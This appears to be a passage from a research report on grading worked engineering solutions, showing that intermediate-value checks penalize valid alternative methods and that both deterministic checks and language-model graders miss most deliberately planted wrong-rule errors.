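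Checking for the reference solution's intermediate values can penalize a valid solution that uses another method. One problem asks for a fluid's vorticity, a measure of its rotation, at a point. The reference solution calculates two rates of change, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. One model simplified the formula to 3x before substituting x = 1.3, and also got 3.9. This valid solution received credit for only one of the three expected values. The share of intermediate values found therefore can't replace end-to-end accuracy.

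Deterministic checks also miss a wrong rule if the numbers are right. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of flow divided by the wetted perimeter, or A/P. The researchers edited one solution to state the rule as P/A but still calculate 6.48/7.5 = 0.864, which is A/P. They planted 60 errors of this kind in correct solutions, and the deterministic checks caught none of them.

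Language models did better but still missed most of these errors. Grok 4.6 caught 22 of the 60, GPT-5 caught 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. They were much better at finding a single wrong digit, catching between 43 and 52 of 60. None flagged any steps the researchers had left unchanged.
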